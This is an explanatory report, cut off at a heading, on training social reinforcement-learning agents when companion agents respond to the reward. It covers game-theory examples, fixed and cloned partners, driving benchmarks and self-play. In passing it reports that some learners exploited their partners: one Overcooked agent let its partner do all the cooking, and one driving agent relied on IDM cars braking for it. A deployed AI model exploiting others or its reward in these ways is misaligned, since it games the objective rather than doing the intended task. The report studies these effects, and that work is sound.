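# Training social agents in simulated worlds whose other agents respond to the reward

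## Why the reward and the other agents cannot be chosen separately

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a rule written by the designer turns what happens into a number, the reward. Training gradually changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Agents trained this way have reached or passed human level at Go and the strategy game StarCraft. But many of the things people would like agents to do are social, such as sharing a road with other drivers, bargaining, keeping to an agreement, or helping someone who asks. An agent cannot practise these skills alone, so a designer who trains one in simulation has to supply other agents for it to interact with.

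Changing a social agent's reward can also change the other agents in its world. They may be learning from its behaviour, they may be copies of it, or the reward may measure their reactions. A robot learning to walk does not have this problem, because the floor stays the same when the designer changes the reward. Comparing two rewards in a social simulation therefore also means comparing two societies, and a reward that does well in one society may do badly in another.

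The difficulty matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some of them propose giving an AI social motives. The essay *Two paths forward*, for example, proposes borrowing and editing the innate drives behind human altruism. Others want to develop or test such motives in simulated societies. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes repeated trials in simulation sandboxes, and Softmax's *Scaling alignment* describes game-like worlds in which every agent learns its role from the others.

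### Agents, rewards and games

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes part of the world's state and chooses an action. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a number from the *reward function*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In the agents that Google DeepMind (2022) describes, the policy is a neural network that takes pixels as input, and learning adjusts the network's weights until it produces competent actions.

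Training aims to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The reward can differ from the outcome the designer cares about. Suppose the designer will judge an agent by the food it gathers, and call that outcome its *material payoff*. The designer may still train the agent on something else, perhaps its own food plus a bonus for the food its neighbours gather, in the hope that this leads to better conduct or even to more food. The designer therefore cannot compare two reward functions by how much reward each agent collected, because an agent that receives a bonus for standing still can collect a large reward without gathering food. The comparison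 has to use the material payoff, or some other measure that stays the same for both.

When an agent is alone in its world, the theory assumes that the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and that this dependence does not change during training. Such a world is called a *Markov decision process*, and some learning algorithms have been proven to converge in worlds of this kind.

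With several agents, the world becomes a *Markov game*. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard definition. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent that also depends on all the agents' actions. In this report, the *learner* is the agent that the simulation is meant to train, and a *companion* is any other agent in it, whether partner, rival or bystander.

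The smallest Markov games have one state and one step, and the most famous of them is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Chen and colleagues use these payoffs in their experiments. An agent whose reward is its own payoff does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

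In most games, an agent's best policy depends on the policies of the other agents. A policy that earns an agent the most reward against given policies of the others is a *best response* to them. A set of policies, one for each agent, is an *equilibrium* if each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than another possible outcome would. In the prisoner's dilemma, when each agent's reward is its own payoff, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, with the payoffs that Chen and colleagues use, two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria.

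### Companions that stay the same and companions that learn

Suppose a companion's policy never changes, and it plays the prisoner's dilemma by tossing a coin each round. The learner then receives an average reward of 3 for defecting (5 or 1 with equal odds) and 1.5 for cooperating (3 or 0). Because these odds are fixed, any single-agent algorithm can find the better action.

The general case works in the same way. Write c(b | s) for the chance that the companions take the joint action b in state s. For each state s and each action a of the learner, average over what the companions might do:

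- next state: T_c(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b c(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)
- reward: r_c(s, a) = Σ_b c(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with one agent. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) says that single-agent algorithms suffice if the other agents are not learning. But c appears on the left of both lines, so if the designer replaces the companions, the learner has a different decision problem, even though the rules of the game are the same.

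A companion with a fixed policy can still react to the learner. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a companion might cooperate in the first round and then copy the learner's previous move. Its rule never changes, but its actions do, and the learner's last move becomes part of the state. If the learner's reward is its own payoff, its discounted total is 3/(1 − γ) for always cooperating, 5 + γ/(1 − γ) for always defecting, and 5/(1 − γ²) for alternating between the two, starting with a defection. When γ exceeds 2/3, always cooperating gives the highest total of the three, so the companion's policy makes cooperation worthwhile for a learner whose reward includes no concern for anyone else.

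Language models react in this way even without training. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on a teacher model's cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue, then placed it among four untrained teammates in the Red-Black Game, a test of cooperation. The cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. With no further training, the same agent raised the success rate of trades in a survival simulation from 21.6% to 91.5%. The teammates' weights were fixed, so any change in their behavior was a response to what the trained agent said and did.

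The companions may learn too. If the coin-tossing companion comes to cooperate only one time in ten, a defecting learner's average falls from 3 to 1.4, even though the learner behaves exactly as before. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states more generally that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment stay the same, because the other agents have updated their policies. This is usually called non-stationarity.

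When the other agent changes its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's return changes but its best response is still to defect. In other games, the best response can change too. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one agent favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors. As the first agent encounters more scissors, it shifts its own play in turn, and this may continue indefinitely. In such cases, the convergence proofs for single-agent learning no longer apply. According to the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an algorithm that treats the other learners as part of a fixed environment may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though it sometimes performs well enough in practice.

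How much this matters varies from world to world, and Chen and colleagues propose a way to measure it. Their *Level of Influence* is the mutual information between the learner's reward and the companion's choice of policy, given the learner's own policy. It measures how much knowing which companion the learner had tells you about the learner's score. To estimate it, they train a number of agents separately, sort them into learners and companions, save versions from different stages of training, let the versions play one another, and compare the spread of the learner's scores with one companion against the spread with all of them. A value of zero means that the companion's policy makes no difference to the learner's reward. In their example, cars keeping their lanes on a motorway come close to zero, while cars at a roundabout do not. When they varied the games and map layouts, training with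 more diverse companions helped the learner most where the measure was high. A builder whose world scores near zero can choose a reward with little thought for the companions, but most worlds built to teach social behaviour will not score near zero, because interaction is what the learner has to learn.

### Learners as each other's lessons

Some researchers see an advantage in having other agents that change. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to put stones along the edge, and after that there is nothing more to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns this trivial puzzle into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

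Leibo and colleagues explain that a learner adapts to the other agents as they currently are. When one of those agents changes strategy, some of the learner's policies become more valuable and others less, which the researchers call a challenge. For example, one of two strategies that used to work equally well may now earn more reward. The learner adapts, its adaptation is a challenge for the others, and they adapt in turn, so the group generates a sequence of tasks that nobody designed, called an *autocurriculum*. This also leads a learner into unfamiliar situations without any special incentive to explore, because even an agent that always does what currently seems best has to change its behavior as the others adapt.

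*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) puts the same idea in terms of data. A reinforcement learner produces its own training data by acting, and in a small, unchanging world it soon stops producing new data because it repeats the same actions in the same states. With several agents, each one's behaviour changes the data the others receive. The paper also gives a practical reason to want opponents who improve at the same pace. A beginner who trained directly against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never receive a reward to learn from, but against other beginners it can find something that works.

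Learners do not always keep meeting new challenges. In rock-paper-scissors, they cycle through the same ones. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect learners to approach an equilibrium, where no new challenges arise. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that even in complex games between two players with opposed interests, only a small set of policies remains at high levels of skill, and these beat one another in a cycle.

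The autocurriculum makes the choice of reward matter more, because two learners with different rewards may have practised on different problems throughout training, as well as ending up with different policies. Suppose each agent in a group of copies earns reward from the others' success, and the group soon settles into always cooperating. From then on none of them meets a cheat, so they get no further practice at dealing with one.

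### How the reward reaches the companions

The other agents can depend on the learner's reward because they adapt to the learner's behaviour, are copies of the learner, or supply the reward themselves. It helps to distinguish these cases because a designer can break the dependence at a different point in each.

The other agents have their own rewards and adapt by learning from the learner's behavior, so a change to the learner's reward affects them through that behavior. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the joint policies of all the agents as a chain, in which each set of policies generates the experience that produces the next set. A new reward changes the learner's first update, which changes the experience behind the other agents' next update, and so on down the chain.

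In an invented stag hunt example, changing only the learner's reward also changes what its companion learns to do. The companion's reward is its own payoff, and it starts out hunting stag one time in three. The learner's reward is its own payoff plus w times the companion's, and the designer sets w. The learner adapts first and the companion second. With w = 0, the learner's average reward is 4/3 for hunting stag and 2 for hunting hare, so it learns to hunt hare. The companion then learns to hunt hare too, because the learner never helps with a stag, and each ends with a payoff of 2. With w = 0.7, the learner's average reward is 3.2 for stag and about 2.9 for hare, so it learns to hunt stag. The companion's best response is then to hunt stag as well, and each ends with a payoff of 4. The tipping point is w = 1/2.

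The companions can be copies of the learner. In the version of self-play that Chen and colleagues describe, the learner trains against companions whose policies stay fixed for a while. At intervals, the program saves the learner's policy and installs it in all of them. The designer's change to the reward then reaches the companions directly, without their having to notice it. If the designer adds a bonus for generosity, the companions become generous too, and the learner finds out how generosity fares among generous companions.

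The learner may receive its reward when other agents thank it, rate it highly, give it things or refrain from punishing it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes one such signal, called "Approval Reward", for future AI systems. With rewards of this sort, the other agents' policies are part of the reward function. The designer writes only the rule that converts reactions into numbers, and the other agents determine which behavior it rewards. Suppose an assistant gets one point each time a simulated user thanks it. If the user thanks it only for correct answers, the code rewards correctness. If the user thanks it after every answer out of politeness, the same code gives the same reward whatever the assistant does, so the assistant learns nothing.

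The three can occur together. Copies of an assistant might rate one another's answers, and adjust their standards as they go.

### The response map

Let R be the learner's reward function, and let C(R) be the behaviour that the companions end up with when the learner trains on R. The function C is the *response map*. If the companions' policies are fixed, C(R) is the same for every R. If the companions adapt, C(R) is whatever they learn in response to the learner that R produces. If they are copies of the learner, C(R) is the learner's own policy, so the goal of training is a policy that is a best response to itself.

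Write J(p, c) for the learner's material payoff when it follows policy p among companions c, and let p₁ and p₂ be the policies that result from two reward functions R₁ and R₂. What the designer wants to know is how J(p₂, C(R₂)) compares with J(p₁, C(R₁)). The difference has two parts:

- the change in the learner, among the old companions: J(p₂, C(R₁)) − J(p₁, C(R₁))
- the change in the companions, for the new learner: J(p₂, C(R₂)) − J(p₂, C(R₁))

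If C is constant, the last line is zero, and a comparison of rewards compares only the rewards. Otherwise, the two parts can have opposite signs, and either can be larger.

The response map is a function only once the training procedure is fixed. In the stag hunt above, if the companion had started out hunting stag three times in four, even the learner with w = 0 would have learned to hunt stag, and both would have ended with 4. Different starting policies, learning speeds or random seeds can lead the same reward to different companions, so a builder who wants to know C(R) has to train more than once and should expect the results to vary. The reward can also affect the number of companions, as well as their behaviour. Leibo and colleagues describe a training scheme, Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which each subpopulation grows in proportion to its success, so a policy that does well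 soon has more agents around it.

### One game, two rewards

The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work through in full. The figures that follow are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Let the learner's reward again be its own payoff plus w times the other's. At w = 0 the reward ignores the other agent, and at w = 1 it counts both equally. The four possible outcomes give the learner these rewards:

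- both cooperate: 3 + 3w
- the learner cooperates, the companion defects: 0 + 5w
- the learner defects, the companion cooperates: 5 + 0w
- both defect: 1 + w

The learner earns more reward by cooperating if w exceeds 2/3 when its companion cooperates (3 + 3w > 5), or 1/4 when its companion defects (5w > 1 + w). The threshold is lower with a defector because cooperating then lowers the learner's own payoff by only 1 and raises the defector's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the learner's own payoff by 2 and raises the companion's by 3.

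The learner defects against any agent at w = 0 and cooperates with any agent at w = 0.7, which is above both thresholds. The comparison between these two values of w uses the learner's material payoff, without the bonus.

| Companion | Payoff with w = 0 | Payoff with w = 0.7 | Reward that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 0 | w = 0 |
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 | w = 0 |
| Copies of the learner | 1 | 3 | w = 0.7 |

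With either of the fixed companions, the designer would conclude that concern for others is a handicap, but with copies the designer would conclude the reverse, even though the game and the measure are the same. At w = 0 the copies all defect. If the learner alone moved to w = 0.7, it would start cooperating with defectors and its score would drop from 1 to 0. But the copies move with it and begin to cooperate, which raises its score from 0 to 3. The net gain of 2 is real within that world, but it comes entirely from the change in the other agents' behavior.

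When w is between the two thresholds, the learner does best by doing the opposite of its companion. At w = 0.5 it defects on a cooperator, for a reward of 5 rather than 4.5, and cooperates with a defector, for 2.5 rather than 1.5. An observer who saw it with only one of these companions would get the wrong idea of how the reward makes it behave. Two separate learners with w = 0.5 can settle with one defecting and the other cooperating, at payoffs of 5 and 0, even though their rewards are the same. Exact copies that must share a single policy cannot divide the roles this way. The only policy that is a best response to itself is to cooperate with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which is 2/3 here and gives an average payoff of about 2.56.

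Simulations with learning agents show the same kind of dependence. *Emergent Collective Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Attitudes*, a conference abstract, reports on agents with individualistic, competitive or cooperative reward functions in a world modelled on the cooking game Overcooked and in a simplified mathematical version of such a setting. In both, the same attitude could lead to different policies depending on the other agents' attitudes. These results are preliminary but consistent with the arithmetic.

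The table could include other companions. One that learns to maximise its own payoff belongs with the companion that always defects, because in a single round defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the learner does. With a companion that repeats the learner's last move, both rewards lead to the same result. In the repeated game, with γ above 2/3, the learner with w = 0 cooperates to protect its own future payoff, the learner with w = 0.7 cooperates anyway, and each gets 3 a round. A designer who trained and tested with that companion alone would see no difference between the two rewards. If the trained agents later met a partner that cooperates unconditionally, and could learn from the encounter, the agent with w = 0 would learn to exploit that partner and the agent with w = 0.7 would not.

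## Holding the other agents fixed

The most direct way to stop the companions from responding to the reward is to fix their policies before training starts. The response map C(R) is then constant, so comparing two rewards measures only the change in the learner, and single-agent algorithms are enough to train it.

Such a companion can still react to the learner, like the one that copied the learner's last move, as long as the learner's effect on it ends with the *episode*, one run of the simulation from start to finish. For example, it can retaliate when the learner cheats if it begins the next episode with its old policy. If a companion learns across episodes, the effect persists and C(R) starts to vary again.

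### How to build a fixed companion

The four main ways to build a fixed agent are to write a script, replay a recording, clone a policy from human data, or freeze a policy from an earlier training run.

Driving benchmarks commonly use a script called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give the rule, which in slightly different symbols is:

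- dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g₀/g)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it aims for, g the gap to the car in front, g₀ a safety margin, and a the acceleration on an empty road. The exponent δ sets how sharply the car eases off as it nears v₀. When the road is clear and the car is slow, both fractions are small and the car accelerates at nearly a. Once the gap shrinks to g₀, the bracket is negative and the car brakes. An IDM car therefore reacts at every step to a learner in front of it, but training does not change the rule it follows.

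One way to hold the other agents fixed is to replay recorded human behaviour. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving simulator that starts from nine-second recordings of real traffic and can replay the movements of every car except the learner's. The replayed cars move as human drivers moved them, but they don't react to the learner. Each follows its recorded path even if the learner is in the way.

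Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into a policy by training a neural network to predict the person's action from the situation at each recorded moment. The clone can respond to situations that nobody recorded, but its predictions get worse as those situations become less like the recorded ones. SMART, a traffic model that Distelzweig and colleagues use, divides driving into half-second movements and predicts the next one for every car, much as a language model predicts the next word.

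To make a frozen companion, the designer trains an agent by reinforcement learning and saves a copy that no longer changes. Chen and colleagues saved four copies of a single self-play agent, at 1.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 5 million training steps, to get a fixed set of test partners with different levels of skill. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network to drive in different styles. In each training episode, every car drew ten reward weights at random and received them as an extra input, so the network learned to adapt its driving to the weights. After training, the designer chooses the weights to get an aggressive, normal or cautious driver.

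The four methods can also be combined. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained one pair of policies to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another pair in which each player maximised its own. Their agent starts each game with the cooperative policy. At every step it estimates how much its partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy, and adds this to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. The agent makes these adjustments within a single game and does not learn between games.

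### What a fixed companion gives the designer and what it leaves out

With fixed companions, a designer can train two learners on different rewards, even a month apart, and know that both trained in the same society. Other researchers can repeat the comparison if they have the same companions. Cloned partners also cost far less than people, who would have to play through millions of training steps.

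However, the learner will adapt to the other agents, including their defects. If an IDM car always stops for an obstacle ahead, the learner can come to rely on it stopping, even if no term in the reward refers to this behavior.

With a fixed companion, the designer also cannot see how others would respond to a new reward. In the invented stag hunt of the last section, raising w from 0 to 0.7 doubled the learner's payoff from 2 to 4, but only because the companion learned to join the hunt. If the companion keeps hunting stag one time in three, the learner with w = 0.7 gets only 4/3, so the designer rejects its reward. The comparison is repeatable, but here it leads to the wrong choice for an agent that will live among others who learn.

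Researchers have measured both these problems and the benefits in some detail in a cooking game and in simulated traffic. Which is greater depends on the companion and the task.

### Cloned partners in a shared kitchen

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. The researchers designed five kitchens, including Cramped Room, where the cooks keep bumping into each other, and Forced Coordination, where neither can deliver a soup without the other's help.

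They recorded pairs of people playing online, and after discarding short and very poor games they had 12 to 17 long games per kitchen. They divided the games into two groups and trained a separate clone on each. One clone served as the training partner, and they kept the other, which they called the human proxy, for testing. Both clones were small networks that sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so a hand-written rule made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

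Carroll and colleagues then compared three main ways of training a cook. The first agent trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training (PBT), in which three agents trained with one another and the worst was periodically replaced with an altered copy of the best. The third trained with the first clone, whose choices the researchers treated as part of the kitchen's dynamics. When this third agent started with the clone, in most kitchens it learned to let the clone do the cooking and collected the shared reward. It therefore had to train by self-play first, before the researchers gradually replaced its partner with the clone.

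In games of 400 steps, the self-play and PBT agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match even an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the clone did much better with the proxy, but still fell short of an agent trained with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues attribute that gap to differences between the clone and the proxy.

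Experiments with planning agents showed how much those differences can matter. A planner that had an exact model of the proxy played well with it, but one that used the training clone as its model got stuck in loops with the proxy, even though both clones came from the same pool of players. The planner stayed stuck partly because the researchers had made the clones deterministic to keep the planning manageable, so the proxy never made a random move that could break a loop.

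Training with a clone also helped when the partners were real people, though the advantage was smaller. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the three trained agents. The clone-trained agent earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, its lead over both self-play (p = .01) and PBT (p < .01) was statistically significant. These figures exclude games in which people mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = .06).

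People learned during the game, which probably explains part of the smaller difference. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving area even when its partner stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. The clone never learns, so the proxy test underestimated how well the self-play agent would do with people. For the same reason, the agent that trained with the clone had no chance to learn that a human partner might adapt to it.

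Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the clone helped only because it behaves more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposes the learner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, since PBT also varies the partners and did no better with the proxy. But their PBT population had only three members, all with the same network design, so it was a weak test of variety. They also acknowledged that training across a much wider range of situations might recover most of the loss. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a human-like partner helps than that it helps because it resembles people.

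### Better clones and language models

Later researchers have continued to use these recordings, and some have found limits in the clones. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones' games with people's games by the share of the cooking and of the deliveries each player did. The clones' games did not cover the full range of the human ones. A learner can therefore do well with a clone but encounter an ordinary division of labour for the first time when it plays with a person.

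*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) keeps the practice of using one clone for training and another only for evaluation. It splits the recordings 70 to 30, which leaves three to five games per kitchen for the evaluation clone. Holding out a clone protects against a learner that has memorised its training partner, but less so against habits the clones share because the same method produced both clones from so few games.

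Other work tries to improve the clone itself. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), the imitating agent also models the inner speech that might guide a person's actions. Paired with a human proxy, it scored 151.8 in Cramped Room, compared with 115.8 for a plain clone, and 227.6 in another kitchen, compared with 215.8. The higher scores show that it cooks better with that proxy, which is useful in a partner, but they don't by themselves show that it acts more like a person.

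The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) addresses likeness to humans more directly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Its designers start from clones of human players and improve them with reinforcement learning, using a regularisation term meant to keep their play human-like. They report that the resulting proxies play better than pure clones and still behave like people. They keep the proxies and most of the human data private so that nobody can train against the test partners. This guards against overfitting to a public set of fixed partners, but it means outside researchers have to rely on the organisers' tests.

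A language model can play the companion without recordings of the task. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) presents a case study of language models as proxies for human teammates, and designers also use them to simulate an assistant's users. Such a model can react a great deal within an episode, as the untrained teammates of Hsing and colleagues did, because its input includes everything said so far. To keep the companion fixed, the designer has to hold its weights, prompt and sampling settings constant and clear its memory between episodes. If a provider updates the model halfway through a comparison of two rewards, the companion is no longer fixed.

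### Replayed and reactive traffic

In a driving simulator, researchers can swap one kind of fixed agent for another while keeping the roads and the learner's reward the same. *NuPlan* (2021), a widely used benchmark for planners, the programs that steer a car, has one task with replayed traffic and one with traffic that reacts. Citing earlier work, it attributes most interventions in simulated driving to traffic that does not react, as when a replayed car drives into the learner's.

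Fu and colleagues trained two groups of learners with the same algorithm and reward, which penalised collisions and leaving the road. One group trained among replayed cars and the other among IDM cars, which in Waymax follow their recorded paths but adjust their speed. The researchers then tested both groups in both kinds of traffic.

| Traffic in training | Traffic in the test | Episodes with a collision |
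|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Replayed | 8.67% |
| Replayed | IDM | 4.91% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% |
| IDM | Replayed | 25.15% |

The learner that trained among IDM cars collided almost four times as often when the traffic stopped making way for it. Fu and colleagues believe that it had learned to exploit the IDM cars, which brake to avoid a crash and so leave the learner little reason to avoid one itself. Some collisions with replayed cars are unrealistic, because a real driver would have braked. But both learners were tested among the same replayed cars, so this cannot explain why one collided at a rate of 25.15% and the one trained with replayed cars at only 8.67%. More surprisingly, the learner trained with replayed cars did slightly better even among IDM cars, so training in traffic that reacts gave worse results in both tests, although such traffic is more realistic in that respect.

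Moving from replayed to IDM traffic can also lower a planner's score. NuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scores 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in IDM traffic, while CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scores 91.3 and 90.6. The recorded human drive drops from 93.5 to 80.3. The human drove sensibly among the cars originally there, but the recording cannot adjust to IDM cars that turn up in different places.

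In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars driven by a model trained on recorded traffic. They found that an IDM car would force its way through a junction because its rule considers only the car ahead, whereas a learned car would yield or steer around the planner's car. The change reversed some rankings. On a set of difficult scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat the learned planner PlanTF by 75.19 to 60.34 among IDM cars, but lost by 67.33 to 73.41 among learned cars.

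This reversal does not settle which planner is better on a real road. In nuPlan-R, only the cars that interact most with the planner's car use the learned model, and the rest replay their recordings. The learned cars imitate recorded drivers, so the benchmark may favour planners that also imitate them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that the scoring contributes too, because some of the rules reward closeness to the human recording and so count against planners that drive well in a different way. The same paper summarises a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues, which also found that replacing IDM with learned traffic lowered scores and changed rankings. These results mean, at least, that a ranking obtained with one fixed traffic model should not be reported as a ranking of the planners in general.

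Distelzweig and colleagues therefore test each planner against eight kinds of traffic, including IDM, replayed cars, SMART and several frozen policies. On a set of highly interactive scenes, one of their planners, which learned by self-play, scores 59.53 among frozen copies of itself and 46.69 among IDM cars. They conclude that it has overfitted to the agents it trained with. But three planners that had never trained with those copies also score 5 to 6 points higher among them than among IDM cars, so the copies are evidently easier to drive with, and only about 7 of the 13 points suggest overfitting. The self-play planner still beats those three in every kind of traffic on these scenes.

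### When to keep the companion and when to rebuild it

A builder can first ask whether the agents that the companion represents would have time to learn how the learner behaves. A driver who meets an unfamiliar car once, at a junction, reacts to it but has no later chance to use what they learned, so a fixed companion that reacts well is a fair stand-in for that driver under any reward. A colleague who shares a kitchen with the agent every day will learn its habits, and so may the public once an agent is common. If a new reward makes a company's cars yield to everyone, the first drivers to meet them will behave like the drivers in the recordings, but a year later many will have learned to cut in.

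Even if the other agents have no time to learn, a new reward can take the learner into situations that the companion's builder never covered. With replayed traffic, the builder can measure how far the learner strays from the recorded car's path, because beyond a short distance the other cars are responding to a driver who is no longer there. With a clone, a small amount of fresh human data gives a better check. Carroll and colleagues measured how well their clones predicted the actions of people playing with the trained agents, and a builder can do the same for the old learner and the new one. If the clone predicts people noticeably worse when they play with the new learner, it needs retraining on the new games. Carroll and colleagues recommend repeating this cycle periodically as the agent changes. With a script, the builder can write a second one that behaves differently and check whether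 the same reward still does better.

If the companion can be trained, the builder can also measure how it would respond to the learners. After training a learner on each reward, the builder holds both learners fixed, trains a separate copy of the companion against each using the companion's own reward, and measures the learners' material payoffs again. The change in the new learner's payoff estimates J(p₂, C(R₂)) − J(p₂, C(R₁)), the part of the comparison that a fixed companion leaves out. If the two rewards keep their order, the fixed companion was good enough for choosing between them. In the stag hunt, the payoffs for w = 0 and w = 0.7 are 2 and 4/3 before this step and 2 and 4 after it. The order reverses, so the builder has to rebuild the companion before relying on the comparison.

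One round of this is enough in the stag hunt, because hunting stag is already the learner's best response to the retrained companion. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the learner's best response would change again, and then the companion's would too. If the companion needs retraining after every round, it is no longer fixed, and the builder might as well train it alongside the learner.

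## Training against copies of the learner

The easiest companion to train alongside the learner is the learner itself. In *self-play*, the designer writes one reward function and trains one policy, and copies of that policy fill the other places in the simulated world. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) calls self-play a key technique behind the breakthroughs in Go, chess and two-player poker. A typical version has five steps:

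1. The program gives the learner a random or pretrained policy and puts a copy of it in each companion's place.
2. The agents play a batch of episodes, and the program records what each one observed, did and received as reward.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the learner's policy so that it earns more reward, treating the copies' behaviour as a fixed part of the world.
4. The program installs the adjusted policy in the copies, either at once or after a set number of updates.
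5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out.

If the copies change at every update, all the players are the same network, and the algorithm can learn from every player's experience. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the two players in turn as the learner, and its update does not account for the opponent being about to change in the same way.

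In the prisoner's dilemma, an algorithm that changed both copies' policies together would arrive at cooperation, which gives each copy 3 instead of the 1 it gets when both defect. But the copy's policy is fixed in step 3, so a learner whose reward is its own payoff gets more by defecting, and in step 4 the copy starts defecting too. Self-play trains towards a policy that is a best response to itself, though another shared policy may be better for every copy.

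### Cycling and past copies

Training may not even reach a policy that is a best response to itself. A rock-paper-scissors player that trains only against its previous version cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so the win rate stays perfect even though the fourth version is the same as the first. In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) attribute such cycles to agents forgetting how to play against earlier versions of themselves.

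Some games don't have this problem. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki et al., 2021) calls a game monotone if the result depends only on the difference between the players' skill ratings. It proves that in such a game, a small step that improves the learner against one opponent never makes it worse against another. The choice of opponent then matters little, except that a far stronger one may give the learner almost nothing to learn from. Rock-paper-scissors is not monotone, because practice against rock makes a player more like paper and so worse against scissors.

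*Fictitious self-play* avoids the cycle by saving every version and drawing the learner's opponent from all of them with equal probability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose the saved versions include r that play rock, p that play paper and s that play scissors. Against all of them together, a new version scores:

- s − p if it plays rock
- r − s if it plays paper
- p − r if it plays scissors

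In a simple rock-paper-scissors example, the first version plays rock, and each later version plays the move that scores highest against all earlier versions. Ties go to the move that the previous version did not play. The first ten versions play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper, which gives four rocks, three papers and three scissors. After a hundred versions, the counts are 34, 33 and 33. When one move becomes too common, the move that beats it scores best and the next versions play it, so the shares tend to one third each, which is the game's only equilibrium.

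The individual versions, however, never converge. The hundredth always plays paper and would lose every game to an opponent that plays scissors. Only the mixture of versions approaches the equilibrium, so the designer has to use that, for example by drawing a saved version at random for each game.

Fictitious self-play can waste many games on weak early versions. *Prioritised fictitious self-play*, which DeepMind's AlphaStar used for StarCraft, draws the harder opponents more often. Samvelyan and colleagues give the probability that learner A meets saved opponent B, out of a set 𝒞 of candidates, as:

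- P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_{C ∈ 𝒞} f(P[A beats C])

One choice of f is f(x) = (1 − x)^k, where a larger k concentrates training on the hardest opponents. If the learner beats three saved versions 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, then with k = 2 their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, and it meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. The program stops choosing a version that the learner always beats, but chooses it again if the learner starts losing to it, as long as the program keeps its win-rate estimates up to date.

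### Which equilibrium, and with whom

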